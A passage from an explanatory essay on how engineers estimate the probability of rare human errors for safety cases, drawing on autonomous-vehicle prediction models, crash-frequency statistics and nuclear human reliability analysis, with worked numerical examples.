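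Since every test case was a lane change, the 81% doesn't measure how often the model would change lanes when a real driver wouldn't. Accuracy was also slightly lower for aggressive drivers, who are presumably the most important to model correctly in a safety proof.

### Pedestrians at a gap and in a game of chicken

Pedestrian models usually predict whether someone will step into a gap between two cars. The survey *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) covers models based on logistic regression, neural networks, reinforcement learning and game theory. Logistic regression, the simplest of these, is the quantal response formula with two actions. If stepping into a gap of g seconds has utility g − 5 and λ is 1, half of all pedestrians accept a five-second gap and 4.7% accept a two-second gap.

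The survey describes studies of how age and phone use affect crossing decisions. These differences matter most for rare acts. Suppose 90% of pedestrians have λ = 2 and the 10% who are looking at their phones have λ = 1. If stepping out has a utility of −3, the distracted 10% make up about two thirds of those who step out. A model fitted to the average pedestrian could easily miss this group.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 volunteers to cross the path of a real automated vehicle 20 times each. They modeled each encounter as Sequential Chicken, which the review *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes as a game in which both sides repeatedly choose whether to slow down or continue. The model's probabilities come from a Nash equilibrium in which each side keeps a small chance of not yielding, so that its threat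 to continue stays credible. Instead of λ, the parameter to fit is the penalty for a collision, measured in seconds of lost time.

The volunteers reached 572 decision points where a collision was possible and got through first at 57% of them. The model matched the rise in their probability of yielding as they approached the vehicle, though Soni and Fox judged the fit on the same data they had used to find the parameter. In the best fit, a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a figure more like millions of seconds in real traffic.

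They give plausible reasons for the low figure. The vehicle moved at 0.2 m/s, the volunteers had to take unnaturally small steps, and people may have been trying not to get uncomfortably close as much as trying not to collide. A passenger in the vehicle had to make an emergency stop three times. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested this safeguard and would have been less aggressive without it.

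A simplified, single-round version of the game shows how strongly the result depends on the collision penalty. If yielding always loses one second and a collision counts as a loss of C seconds, then in the mixed equilibrium each side continues with probability 1/C, and both continue with probability 1/C². Both therefore continue in one encounter in nine when C = 3, and in one in a trillion when C = 1,000,000. The experiment supports the general shape of the model, but its fitted penalty can't be applied to a street.

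### Why an average score can hide a bad estimate

All these tests score a model on the choices people usually make, so a wrong estimate for a rare act barely changes the score. Suppose pedestrians step out once in 10,000 chances. One model estimates this correctly, while another estimates once in 100,000. In a sample of 572 choices, there is a 94% chance that nobody steps out, and in that case the wrong model has a slightly higher likelihood. Even with 13,863 choices, the wrong model has the higher likelihood a quarter of the time. The share of correct predictions is no better as a measure, because a model that predicts pedestrians never step out would be right 99.99% of the time.

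The data contain so few rare acts that their probabilities have to come from the formula. Two possible formulas are a quantal response model with λ = 2 and a version of it in which 1% of people choose at random. For a mild mistake, with utility −0.5 against 0 for the better action, the models give probabilities of 26.9% and 27.1%, and telling them apart would take a very large sample. For a grave mistake, with utility −7, the probability is 1 in 1.2 million under the first model and 1 in 200 under the second. An engineer could justify either model with the same ordinary data, but the resulting safety bounds would differ by a factor of about 6,000.

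## Can data show how often people do rare and dangerous things?

To find out whether pedestrians make a grave mistake once in 1.2 million chances or once in 200, an engineer could watch people who face exactly that choice. If she watches about 600 people and they all wait, she can reject the figure of 1 in 200. To support the figure of 1 in 1.2 million, she would need to watch about 3.6 million people and see them all wait.

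### Three divided by n

Suppose each person makes the mistake with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n people all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any larger p would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the last column of the table, each ten-second stretch of driving is one observation.

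| Upper bound | Clean observations needed | Continuous driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 50 minutes |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 347 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 95 years |

These figures are minimums, because a single event in the sample raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A sample with no events is also unlikely unless the true probability is much lower than the bound. If the true probability is exactly 10⁻⁸, a sample of 300 million has only a 5% chance of containing no events.

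The observations also have to be independent. Soni and Fox's pedestrian experiment produced 572 decision points from only 27 volunteers. If the danger comes from a few reckless people, the relevant sample size is 27, and finding no reckless person among them would show only that such people make up less than about a tenth of the population.

### Ten seconds on a German highway

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) provide the most direct test of whether learned models of people can support small failure probabilities, in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*. They found no safety threshold δ below 0.001 in earlier work on planning around people. For the noisy rational model, another name for the quantal response model, the smallest threshold was 0.01.

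A car that is safe with probability 0.999 over every ten seconds may have a safety violation about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues put the probability of a violation in ten seconds below 10⁻⁷ for human drivers and want machines to reach 10⁻⁸, which would allow one violation in 32 years of continuous driving. Their figure for humans is of the same order of magnitude as the US average mentioned earlier, since two crashes per million miles is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per ten seconds at 30 mph.

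Their data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, which they cut into ten-second trajectories. The model used the first two seconds, along with the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, to predict the other eight. Its prediction was a tube around the expected path that should contain the real path with probability 1 − δ. A violation occurred when the car left the tube.

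The researchers made the task as easy as they could. Every test trajectory had matches in the training data that stayed within two feet of it for the first two seconds, so the models never had to generalize to a new situation. The researchers also gave the models the lane each driver was heading for. They counted only violations in the first two seconds, because a real planner would soon update its prediction.

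Even so, a Gaussian (bell curve) model predicted the number of violations well only for δ of about 0.01 or more. At smaller values, its errors grew to orders of magnitude, and mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians did no better. The noisy rational model had the same problem because Cheng and colleagues measured utility by distance from the best path, which turns the model into a Gaussian. A different utility would give a different shape, which would also need to be justified.

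The tubes were also too wide to be useful. At five standard deviations, or a δ of roughly 10⁻⁷, the tube around a car staying in its lane spread into the lanes on either side. A planner that stayed out of the tube could hardly drive alongside another car, the same problem that worst-case sets cause.

More data can't correct a model that assumes the wrong shape for a distribution. Cheng and colleagues showed this by fitting a Gaussian to 10,000 artificial data points and testing it on 10 million more from the same source. When the source was a Gaussian with some uneven noise added, rare points occurred about ten times as often as the model predicted, and a larger training set did not help.

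### Trillions of kilometers

Quantile regression avoids the problem of shape by directly estimating a tube that contains a fraction 1 − δ of the recorded paths. But when δ is one in a million, hardly any recorded paths lie outside the tube, so the data barely determine where its edge should be.

Cheng and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in data made the smallest δ that the method could predict accurately ten times smaller. If that trend continues down to 10⁻⁸, the method would need data from trillions of kilometers of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometers in 2018.

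That is a long extrapolation from one set of highway recordings, but artificial data gave the same trend, and learning theory offers a reason for it. Cheng and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of observations N that a method needs to learn such a tube:

N ≥ constant × [ (1/δ) × ln(1/δ) + D/δ ].

D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the model is. It is the largest number of points that the model can divide into "inside" and "outside" in every possible way. For a flexible model, the second term dominates, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/δ. With D = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸, D/δ is 10¹¹.

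This also explains why the projection is so much larger than the distance calculated from the 3/n rule. At 30 m/s, 300 million ten-second stretches add up to only 90 million kilometers. The 3/n rule tests a single boundary fixed in advance, while a prediction method has to find a boundary for every kind of situation from the same data.

A related method, scenario optimization, draws a tube around all the recorded trajectories and bounds the chance that the next one will fall outside it. With 40,000 trajectories, this bound, δ, was about 10⁻⁴, close to what 3/n gives when n is the number of trajectories.

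Engineers have a standard way to avoid running that many tests on hardware, which is to combine independent parts. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together once in 100 million, and nobody has to test either of them 300 million times. Cheng and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for predicting people, because two predictors that learned from the same recordings are likely to miss the same swerve.

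One weakness in their argument is that leaving the tube isn't the same as causing a crash. If only one surprise in a thousand led to a collision, a δ of 10⁻⁵ for the prediction would be enough. But the engineer would then need evidence for the one in a thousand. The other weakness is that the lower bound holds for methods that must work whatever the true distribution is. A method that assumes something about the shape of the rare events can get by with less data, provided the assumption is right. (Cheng and colleagues' own remedy is to replace some of the probabilities with contracts, rules of behavior that people can be relied on to follow.)

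### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory relies on this kind of assumption. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record, and road safety researchers use it to estimate crash frequency from near misses. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

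The researcher first chooses a measure of how close two road users came to a crash. A common one is time to collision, the time until they would touch if both kept their speed and direction. A car that is 12 m behind another and closing at 8 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The time to collision is zero at contact. The researcher records the lowest value from each encounter.

The next step is to pick a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters that fell below it. Let y be how far an encounter fell below the threshold. A near miss at 1.1 seconds has y = 0.4, and a crash has y = 1.5.

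The researcher then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to these values:

P(an encounter goes further than y) = (1 + ξ × y/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A mathematical theorem says that the tails of a very wide range of distributions approach this form as the threshold becomes more extreme. That is why researchers feel entitled to use the curve beyond their data. Setting y = 1.5 gives the share of near misses that end in contact, and multiplying by the number of near misses in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

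Suppose an intersection has 20 near misses an hour, or 175,200 a year, and the fitted σ is 0.4. The answer then depends on ξ as follows.

| ξ | Near misses that end in a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,024 | 171 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 65,536 | 2.7 |
| −0.27 | none | 0 |

When ξ is negative, the curve stops at y = σ/|ξ|. With ξ = −0.27 it stops at 1.48, just short of contact, so the model implies that a crash can't happen. Real estimates of ξ vary by far more than this. When Liu and colleagues repeated a one-hour simulation of the same intersection five times, their estimates ranged from −0.42 to −0.04.

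### Checking the predictions against crash records

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the traffic with a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 19 countries. They then fitted the tail to the simulated near misses and compared the results with police records for 2021 to 2023. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the predictions, the predictions for all five intersections fell inside the 95% confidence intervals of the recorded crash rates. When they pooled the hours before fitting, three did. At one of the others, the pooled curve ended before the point of contact, so it predicted no crashes, although the police had recorded two in three years.

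Scoring five out of five is weak evidence here because the intervals are very wide, as each intersection had only one to eight recorded crashes over the three years. For an intersection with one crash a year, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have scored five out of five. The formula, as printed, also seems to omit a factor. It multiplies the probability of contact by the number of observation periods in a year, but because the tail is fitted to individual near misses, it should also multiply by the number of near misses in each period.

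Liu and colleagues also tried counting the simulated drivers' crashes directly. Three intersections had none in five simulated hours. The other two had 1 and 27, which scale up to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year, compared with recorded rates of 0.67 and 2.67. The model had learned ordinary driving and even plausible near misses, but its training data contained hardly any crashes.

A learned simulator can do better. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometer in a simulation of one roundabout, against a real rate of 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. The match is close, but it covers only one site, where the crash rate per kilometer is about a hundred times the US average and there are therefore far more crashes to compare with.

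Studies of real near misses have also had some success. Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, filmed three intersections in Queensland for four days each and selected the worst rear-end conflict in each signal cycle. Their estimates fell within the confidence intervals of the recorded crashes. They also mention an earlier study of freeway lane changes that had a relatively high prediction error.

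How much the threshold matters is clear from Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*. They had 11 hours of video from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, and measured post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. They then estimated yearly crashes with several ways of choosing the threshold. These are the results for the intersection of Fraser Highway and 168 Street:

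| Way of choosing the threshold | Estimated crashes per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Their best model, which fits the threshold along with everything else | 3.5 | 0 to 38 |
| Quantile regression | 199 | 47 to 648 |
| Reading it off diagnostic plots | 357 | 25 to 1,268 |
| *Recorded crashes* | *3.3* | *1.6 to 6.1* |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100, although they all come from the same video. Reading the threshold off plots gave the worst results here, yet it is the most common method, and Liu and colleagues used it in Leeds. Yue and colleagues found that their best model's estimate was very close to the crash record, but its interval still reaches 38 crashes a year.

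A better fit to the near misses did not mean better crash estimates either. At all three intersections, quantile regression fit the observed near misses slightly better than the model with the best crash estimates did. Without crash records, which do not exist for a new kind of vehicle, an engineer would have had reason to prefer quantile regression, the method that was wrong by a factor of 60.

The number of dangerous events found also depends on the measure used. Time to collision is infinite for a driver following half a meter behind a truck at the same speed, so this dangerous habit doesn't register until the truck brakes. Some researchers count hard braking or sharp steering instead, but *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* reports that their cutoffs differ so much that the same driving data can yield different numbers of near-crashes.

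Near misses also tend to come in clusters. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) found that successive near misses at an intersection were related, and its model allows each to depend on the one before. Treating them as independent would make the data seem more informative than they are.

Predicting crashes from near misses assumes that a crash is a more extreme near miss. That is plausible for a driver who misjudges a gap, because many others misjudge it slightly less. It is much less plausible for a driver who falls asleep, since he may drive normally all week and then hit something without braking. Other people's near misses would not have predicted that crash.

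### What the recordings contain

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and leave them there for months. The 100-Car study, which Virginia Tech ran in the early 2000s, covered about two million miles and recorded 69 crashes, many of them minor. Its successor, SHRP 2, followed more than 3,000 drivers at six sites in the United States. The recordings show where a driver was looking and whether she was holding a phone just before something went wrong, which police reports seldom establish. They show other road users only near the volunteer's car.

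Because crashes are so rare, these studies usually count safety-critical events, in which a last-second maneuver prevents a crash. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* notes that researchers assume these events rise and fall with crashes. *Enhancing traffic safety analysis with digital twin technology* lists underreporting and misclassification among the faults in the crash records that could test this assumption. If half of all minor crashes go unreported, a model that matches the record predicts only half as many minor crashes as actually occur.

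Drone recordings capture every vehicle on a stretch of road, and drivers who don't notice the camera have no reason to behave differently. But each car is in view only briefly, drones seldom fly in heavy rain, and the footage doesn't show which drivers are drunk or tired.

Recordings of crowds are smaller still. Trautman's 488 robot runs in a dining hall are a large experiment for that field, but something that never happened in 488 independent runs could still happen in one run out of 160. Most public recordings of pedestrians also show people walking among other people, with no car or robot to react to. They can help a planner predict where people will walk in the next few seconds, but they contain almost nothing about people stepping in front of a moving vehicle.

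### Making rare events common in simulation

Importance sampling cuts the number of tests needed to measure a small failure rate. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the steps. Start with a distribution p that says how often each situation occurs in real traffic. Choose a second distribution q in which dangerous situations are much more common. Test the car on N situations drawn from q, and correct for the exaggeration by giving each crash a weight of p/q:

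estimated crash rate = (1/N) × [sum of p(x)/q(x) over the tests x that ended in a crash].

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one pass out of a million, and the car always hits her when she does. Ordinary simulation needs about 100 million passes to produce 100 crashes. If the simulated pedestrian steps out once in 100 passes instead, about 10,000 passes are enough. Each crash then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 10⁻⁴/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true rate.

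Feng, Liu and colleagues took this much further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to become dangerous at the moments that mattered most, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

These methods quickly measure what a car does when a pedestrian steps out, but not how often pedestrians step out. That frequency is an input, included in the weight p/q. If the true frequency is one in 100,000 passes, the estimate above is ten times too low, and more simulation would not reveal the error.

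### Data from whole fleets

Self-driving cars record everyone around them, and they have now driven enough miles to show that some behaviors are very rare. Waymo's researchers published a crash comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. At an average of 20 mph, that is about a billion ten-second stretches. If a behavior occurred in none of them, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per stretch, which is below Cheng and colleagues' target.

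That bound is an average over all stretches, most of which contain nothing of interest. A behavioral model needs a probability for a particular situation, such as a group waiting at a curb with a two-second gap in traffic. If one stretch in 10,000 contains that situation, the sample shrinks to 100,000 stretches and the bound rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The recordings also show only how people in a handful of cities act around one cautious and easily recognized kind of car.

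Still, fleet data weaken the strongest reading of Cheng and colleagues' argument. Learning accurate tubes for every situation may require trillions of kilometers of driving, but a company that can specify a few dangerous behaviors in advance can bound how often each occurs with far fewer kilometers.

### Proving a failure rate instead of proving safety

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop trying to prove that a robot or car never fails, because there are too many possible situations and proofs that cover all of them are too conservative. Ordinary simulation is feasible but doesn't guarantee that the simulator is right. The paper proposes proving that the failure rate is below a stated threshold, which developers would then lower step by step. Its example thresholds are 10⁻⁹ per flight hour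 for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects.

Their plan divides all situations into two groups. In the first, formal methods prove that the system never fails. For the rest, the developer samples situations in simulation and shows that

observed failure rate + sampling error + error in the model of the system + error in the model of the surroundings < threshold.

This breakdown is useful because it separates errors that a single simulated crash rate would combine. More simulation reduces the sampling error, and importance sampling reduces it faster, but neither affects the two modeling errors. The formal proofs do not reduce them either. The paper's supplement shows that setting aside the proven situations leaves both modeling errors exactly as they were.

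The error in the model of the surroundings includes errors about how other people behave. To meet a threshold of 10⁻⁸, a developer has to know to within 10⁻⁸ how often people create the situations in which the system fails. He and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio between the real and simulated distributions and improving the simulator where the two differ most. But there are few real observations of the rare situations that matter, so estimating the ratio runs into the same sample-size problem. They also doubt that extreme value theory can make up for the missing data, because its assumptions may not hold in most practical cases.

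They also suggest modeling the behavior of surrounding drivers from recordings of ordinary traffic, with parameters that don't depend on the system under test. This is convenient because the system must be verified again after every software update, and the same model of other drivers could be reused each time. But the assumption that the parameters don't depend on the system is doubtful if drivers change their habits around automated cars.

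He and colleagues criticize traditional risk assessment for filling gaps in the data with expert judgment, arguing that different experts get different results. But their own inequality requires an estimate of how wrong the model of other people is, and for the rarest behavior, an expert's estimate may be the only one available.

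## How well has nuclear engineering predicted human error?

Nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of human mistakes for half a century, a practice called human reliability analysis, often with little more than expert judgment. Regulators use these estimates when deciding whether a plant is safe enough. Researchers have compared the predictions with what trained crews did in realistic simulators.

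### How a mistake enters the calculation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, and later probabilistic risk assessments followed its method. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as the failure of the pumps that supply the steam generators with water, and draws an event tree that branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree for each safeguard then lists the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would make it fail.

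Each mistake in these trees has a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task. Suppose a plant loses its normal water supply once in ten years, and the backup pumps then fail once in 10,000 times. The crew's last resort is "bleed and feed", which means opening relief valves to let hot coolant out of the reactor while pumping cold water in. If crews fail at this once in 100 attempts, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

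0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per year.

If they fail seven times in ten, it is 7 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is 70 times higher with the same equipment.

In their 1983 handbook on THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories described a standard way to estimate the probability of human error. The analyst divides a task into steps such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up an error probability for each step, adjusts it for the working conditions and combines the results.

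### One estimate with SPAR-H

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is a much shorter procedure. It starts from a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do) and 0.001 for action (doing it). The figure for action comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button. The analyst then rates eight conditions and multiplies the nominal probability by a factor for each. These are some of the factors for time, stress and training:

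| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10 |
| High stress | 2 | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5 |
| Little training or experience | 10 | 3 |

Suppose a poorly trained crew has to diagnose a fault under high stress, with barely enough time. The factors multiply to 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which can't be a probability. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. With N for the nominal probability and C for the combined factor,

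P = N × C / [N × (C − 1) + 1] = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67.

The correction multiplies the odds of failure by 200, rather than the probability, so the resulting probability can never exceed 1. For example, odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99.

If the crew has enough time to act after the diagnosis, the action part is 0.001 × 2 × 3 = 0.006. SPAR-H adds the two parts, for a total of about 0.675. An analyst who considered the same crew adequately trained would get 0.2 for diagnosis and 0.002 for action, so a disagreement over one rating changes the estimate more than threefold.

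### Two operators who can make the same mistake

Plants often have a second operator check the first operator's work. However, both may make the same mistake, because they may read the same gauge, follow the same procedure and have the same training. Two predictors trained on the same recordings may likewise make the same mistake.

THERP has five levels of dependence between two operators' errors. N is now the probability that the second operator errs if the errors are independent, and the last two columns assume an error probability of 0.001 for each operator.

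| Dependence | Chance the second errs after the first has | Value | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.051 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.144 | 1 in 7,000 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

At high dependence, a second operator at most halves the risk. If the first operator errs, the second also errs with probability (1 + N)/2, where N is the second operator's error probability when working independently. Choosing a more careful second operator lowers N but hardly helps, because (1 + N)/2 can't fall below 1/2. Even at low dependence, a second operator can't reduce the risk more than twentyfold.

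The same effect would change the calculation for the ten people at the curb. If one person stepping out creates a 50% chance that somebody else follows, the car hits somebody about once in 200 passes instead of once in 22,000.

Each of the five formulas is a weighted average of N and 1, with the 1 weighted at 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

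A model of a whole plant can contain thousands of combinations of mistakes, and an analyst can easily miss a factor that two mistakes share. To guard against such overlooked dependence, some guidance sets a minimum probability of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ for any combination, though practice varies. These minimums don't come from measurements.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes the largest test of human reliability analysis (HRA) methods. Fourteen licensed crews handled emergencies in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible failures. The crews didn't know what would happen, and the researchers who scored the predictions saw the crews' results only after reviewing the analysts' work.

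Each emergency had an easy and a hard version. In one emergency, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator. All 14 crews managed this in the easy version. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak had also failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not complete the task in time.

The other emergency was a loss of water to the steam generators, as in the bleed-and-feed example. The procedure calls for bleed and feed once the water level in two of the three generators falls below 12%. In the hard version, two of the three level readings were faulty and never fell that low. Because of technical problems, only ten crews could be analyzed, and only three of them started bleed and feed before the generators ran dry. Two of those three were following a different rule, triggered when reactor pressure rose after they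 had difficulties with the procedure. Only one crew worked out that the readings were wrong.

Even without the highest and lowest estimates, the analysts' probabilities of the same failure typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the burst tube and ten or slightly more for the loss of water. As a group, the estimates for the burst tube mostly followed the tasks' actual order of difficulty. But some teams gave very easy and very hard tasks failure probabilities within a factor of ten of each other.

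Some estimates for the hardest tasks were much too low. In some cases, the analysts had hardly considered diagnosis. In others, they had correctly identified what would trouble the crew but hadn't raised the probability of error to match. Because no method was consistently too high or too low, a regulator can't correct for the bias by adjusting every estimate in the same direction, and the NRC researchers warned against using any of the methods as a cautious first screen.

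The experiment could reveal these errors because failures were common, but ten crews are too few to show whether 0.001 is the right failure probability for an easy task. By the statistical method the researchers used for the loss of water, ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure probability from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 6. Seven failures in ten give a proportionally much narrower range, from about 44% to 88%. Halden therefore tested the high probabilities fairly well and the low ones hardly at all, although a plant's safety case depends on both.

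The results also contradicted the usual treatment of dependence between errors. All seven crews that missed the deadline for bleed and feed later started it in time to prevent core damage. Most teams had used THERP's rules and predicted far more repeated failures. If each crew had a 1/2 chance of failing again, the probability of all seven recovering would have been 1/128. The researchers suggest that new information can outweigh the effect of an earlier mistake. A crew that has misread a gauge may well reconsider when the steam generators run dry, but a colleague checking the same faulty gauge gets no new information. THERP's rules give more weight to whether two tasks share a crew, location or procedure than to what the crew learns between them.

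### Similar numbers for different reasons

The Halden study couldn't separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it, because only one method had more than one team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) had nine teams use four methods, with at least two teams per method. Four crews from an American plant went through three scenarios in their own simulator, though one crew could not finish one of them. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a training session and interview the instructors, as they would for a real assessment.

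The estimates varied less than at Halden, and most of them fell as the tasks became easier. The plant visits may have helped, but some analysts had taken part in the Halden study and most knew its results, so they may simply have learned from it.

However, when Forester and colleagues compared the teams' reasoning, they found that teams with similar numbers sometimes expected crews to fail for different reasons. One team might attribute most of the risk to diagnosis, while another attributed it to carrying out the response. A plant manager who wanted to reduce the risk would then get conflicting advice from two similar estimates. The interviews also caused some disagreement, because analysts formed different impressions from talking to the instructors.

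With only four crews, the study provides even less evidence than Halden on whether low probability estimates are accurate. It does show that agreement between experts is weak evidence of accuracy, which matters when an expert's estimate has to replace missing data.

### Mistakes that are missing from the tree

Most human failures included in risk assessments are errors of omission, in which the crew doesn't do something it should. An error of commission is a harmful act that the situation didn't call for. Operators made one at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they cut back the emergency cooling because they inferred from their instruments that the reactor had too much water. It was actually losing water through a stuck valve. An event tree that covers only whether the cooling starts would leave out this error.

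The NRC developed ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, partly to find such errors. The analyst takes a harmful act and looks for circumstances in which a competent crew would think it right, such as a faulty gauge combined with a procedure written for a different fault. Experts then estimate the probabilities in

P(error) = sum over circumstances of [P(circumstance) × P(error in that circumstance)].

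Suppose a misleading gauge fault accompanies one emergency in 200, and 70% of crews fail when it does. This fault alone contributes 0.0035 to the probability of failure, more than three times SPAR-H's nominal error probability for an action. The calculation replaces one small probability that is hard to measure with two that are easier to check. Engineers may have records of how often gauges fail, and testing ten crews in a simulator can give a rough estimate of how often people are misled.

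Analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which a crew might err, just as they have to list what a pedestrian might do. At Halden, analysts using methods that looked for ways a crew could go wrong, including ATHEANA, often described in advance what crews later did. But their probability estimates were not necessarily more accurate, because turning a convincing account into a number still required expert judgment.

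The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, responded to the disagreement between analysts by developing a new method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017). A later NRC version, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The analyst selects how each of these could fail and which conditions affect them, and software calculates the human error probability. This gives analysts a common structure, but they still have to judge the conditions. Neither the Halden study nor its American successor tested IDHEAS.

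### Learning from simulators

Researchers now collect simulator results more systematically. The NRC's SACADA database and South Korea's HuREX program use full-scale simulators. Idaho National Laboratory's SHEEP program uses simpler simulators, with 36 professional operators and 36 students as participants.

Yang and Park used the SHEEP data to estimate how strongly one error depends on another. Suppose w participants fail a task, and m of those also fail a later one. If k is the later task's error probability without any influence from earlier mistakes, then

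degree of dependence = (m/w − k) / (1 − k).

The analysis covers students raising the power of a simulated reactor, because professionals made hardly any mistakes on the same simplified simulator. In eight example pairs of tasks, the estimated dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. The samples are tiny, and one of the 100% estimates comes from a single student who failed two successive steps.

The choice of k is a bigger problem. Yang and Park used SPAR-H's nominal value of 0.001, although between 6% and 33% of the students failed the earlier task in each example. In one pair of tasks, five students failed the first and one of them also failed the second, which gives a dependence of 20%. If students fail the second task one time in five anyway, the dependence is zero. Weaker students may also fail both tasks without one error causing the other. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and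 list the assumed k among its limitations. Their formula could be useful with more data, but these estimates do not yet justify replacing THERP's weights.

### Why sabotage gets no probability

Human reliability analysis covers people who are trying to run the plant safely. For sabotage, US regulation uses a design basis threat, which specifies the numbers, skills and equipment of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. The public rule describes a well-trained, armed group that may attack from several directions, have help from an insider and use vehicle bombs. The rule also covers cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the exact numbers secret and tests each plant's guards against a mock attack at least once every three years.

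The design basis threat limits what attackers are assumed to be capable of, and the plant's operator has to assume that they will do whatever causes the most damage within those limits. It is therefore a worst-case model, and it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

Attacks on reactors are treated separately partly because they are too rare to give a useful frequency, and partly because an attacker chooses the time and target and can respond to the defenses. Two independent pumps will rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker can break both.

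Security analysts can still use the fault trees from the risk assessment. They ignore the probabilities of random failure and look for the smallest sets of equipment whose loss could damage the core. The plant then has to keep at least one item in each set working during an attack.

The worst-case approach would be of little use for ordinary mistakes. If a safety review assumed that every operator might do the most harmful thing possible at every moment, hardly any plant that relied on its crew could pass. Even the security rules need a limit, because a plant can't hold off an army. US regulations excuse plant owners from defending against attacks by an enemy of the United States and leave that task to the government.

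Critics object to how the NRC sets the limit on the attacks that plants must be able to defend against. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the NRC had removed some weapons from its staff's proposed threat after the industry objected. This created the appearance that the NRC had considered what plants could reasonably defend against as well as what attackers might do. The safety guarantee covers only attacks up to the limit. Without a probability for stronger attacks, nobody can say how much risk they pose, and a regulator can't easily compare the benefit of more guards with that of another backup pump.

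The lack of a numerical estimate for the risk of terrorism has also led to legal disputes. The NRC argued that it didn't need to consider terrorism in environmental reviews, partly because nobody could meaningfully quantify the risk. In 2006, a federal appeals court rejected this argument in a case about spent fuel at Diablo Canyon in California, holding that a risk can deserve study even if nobody can quantify it. Another appeals court sided with the NRC in 2009 in a case about a New Jersey plant, because it found the effects of a terrorist attack too remote from the licensing decision.

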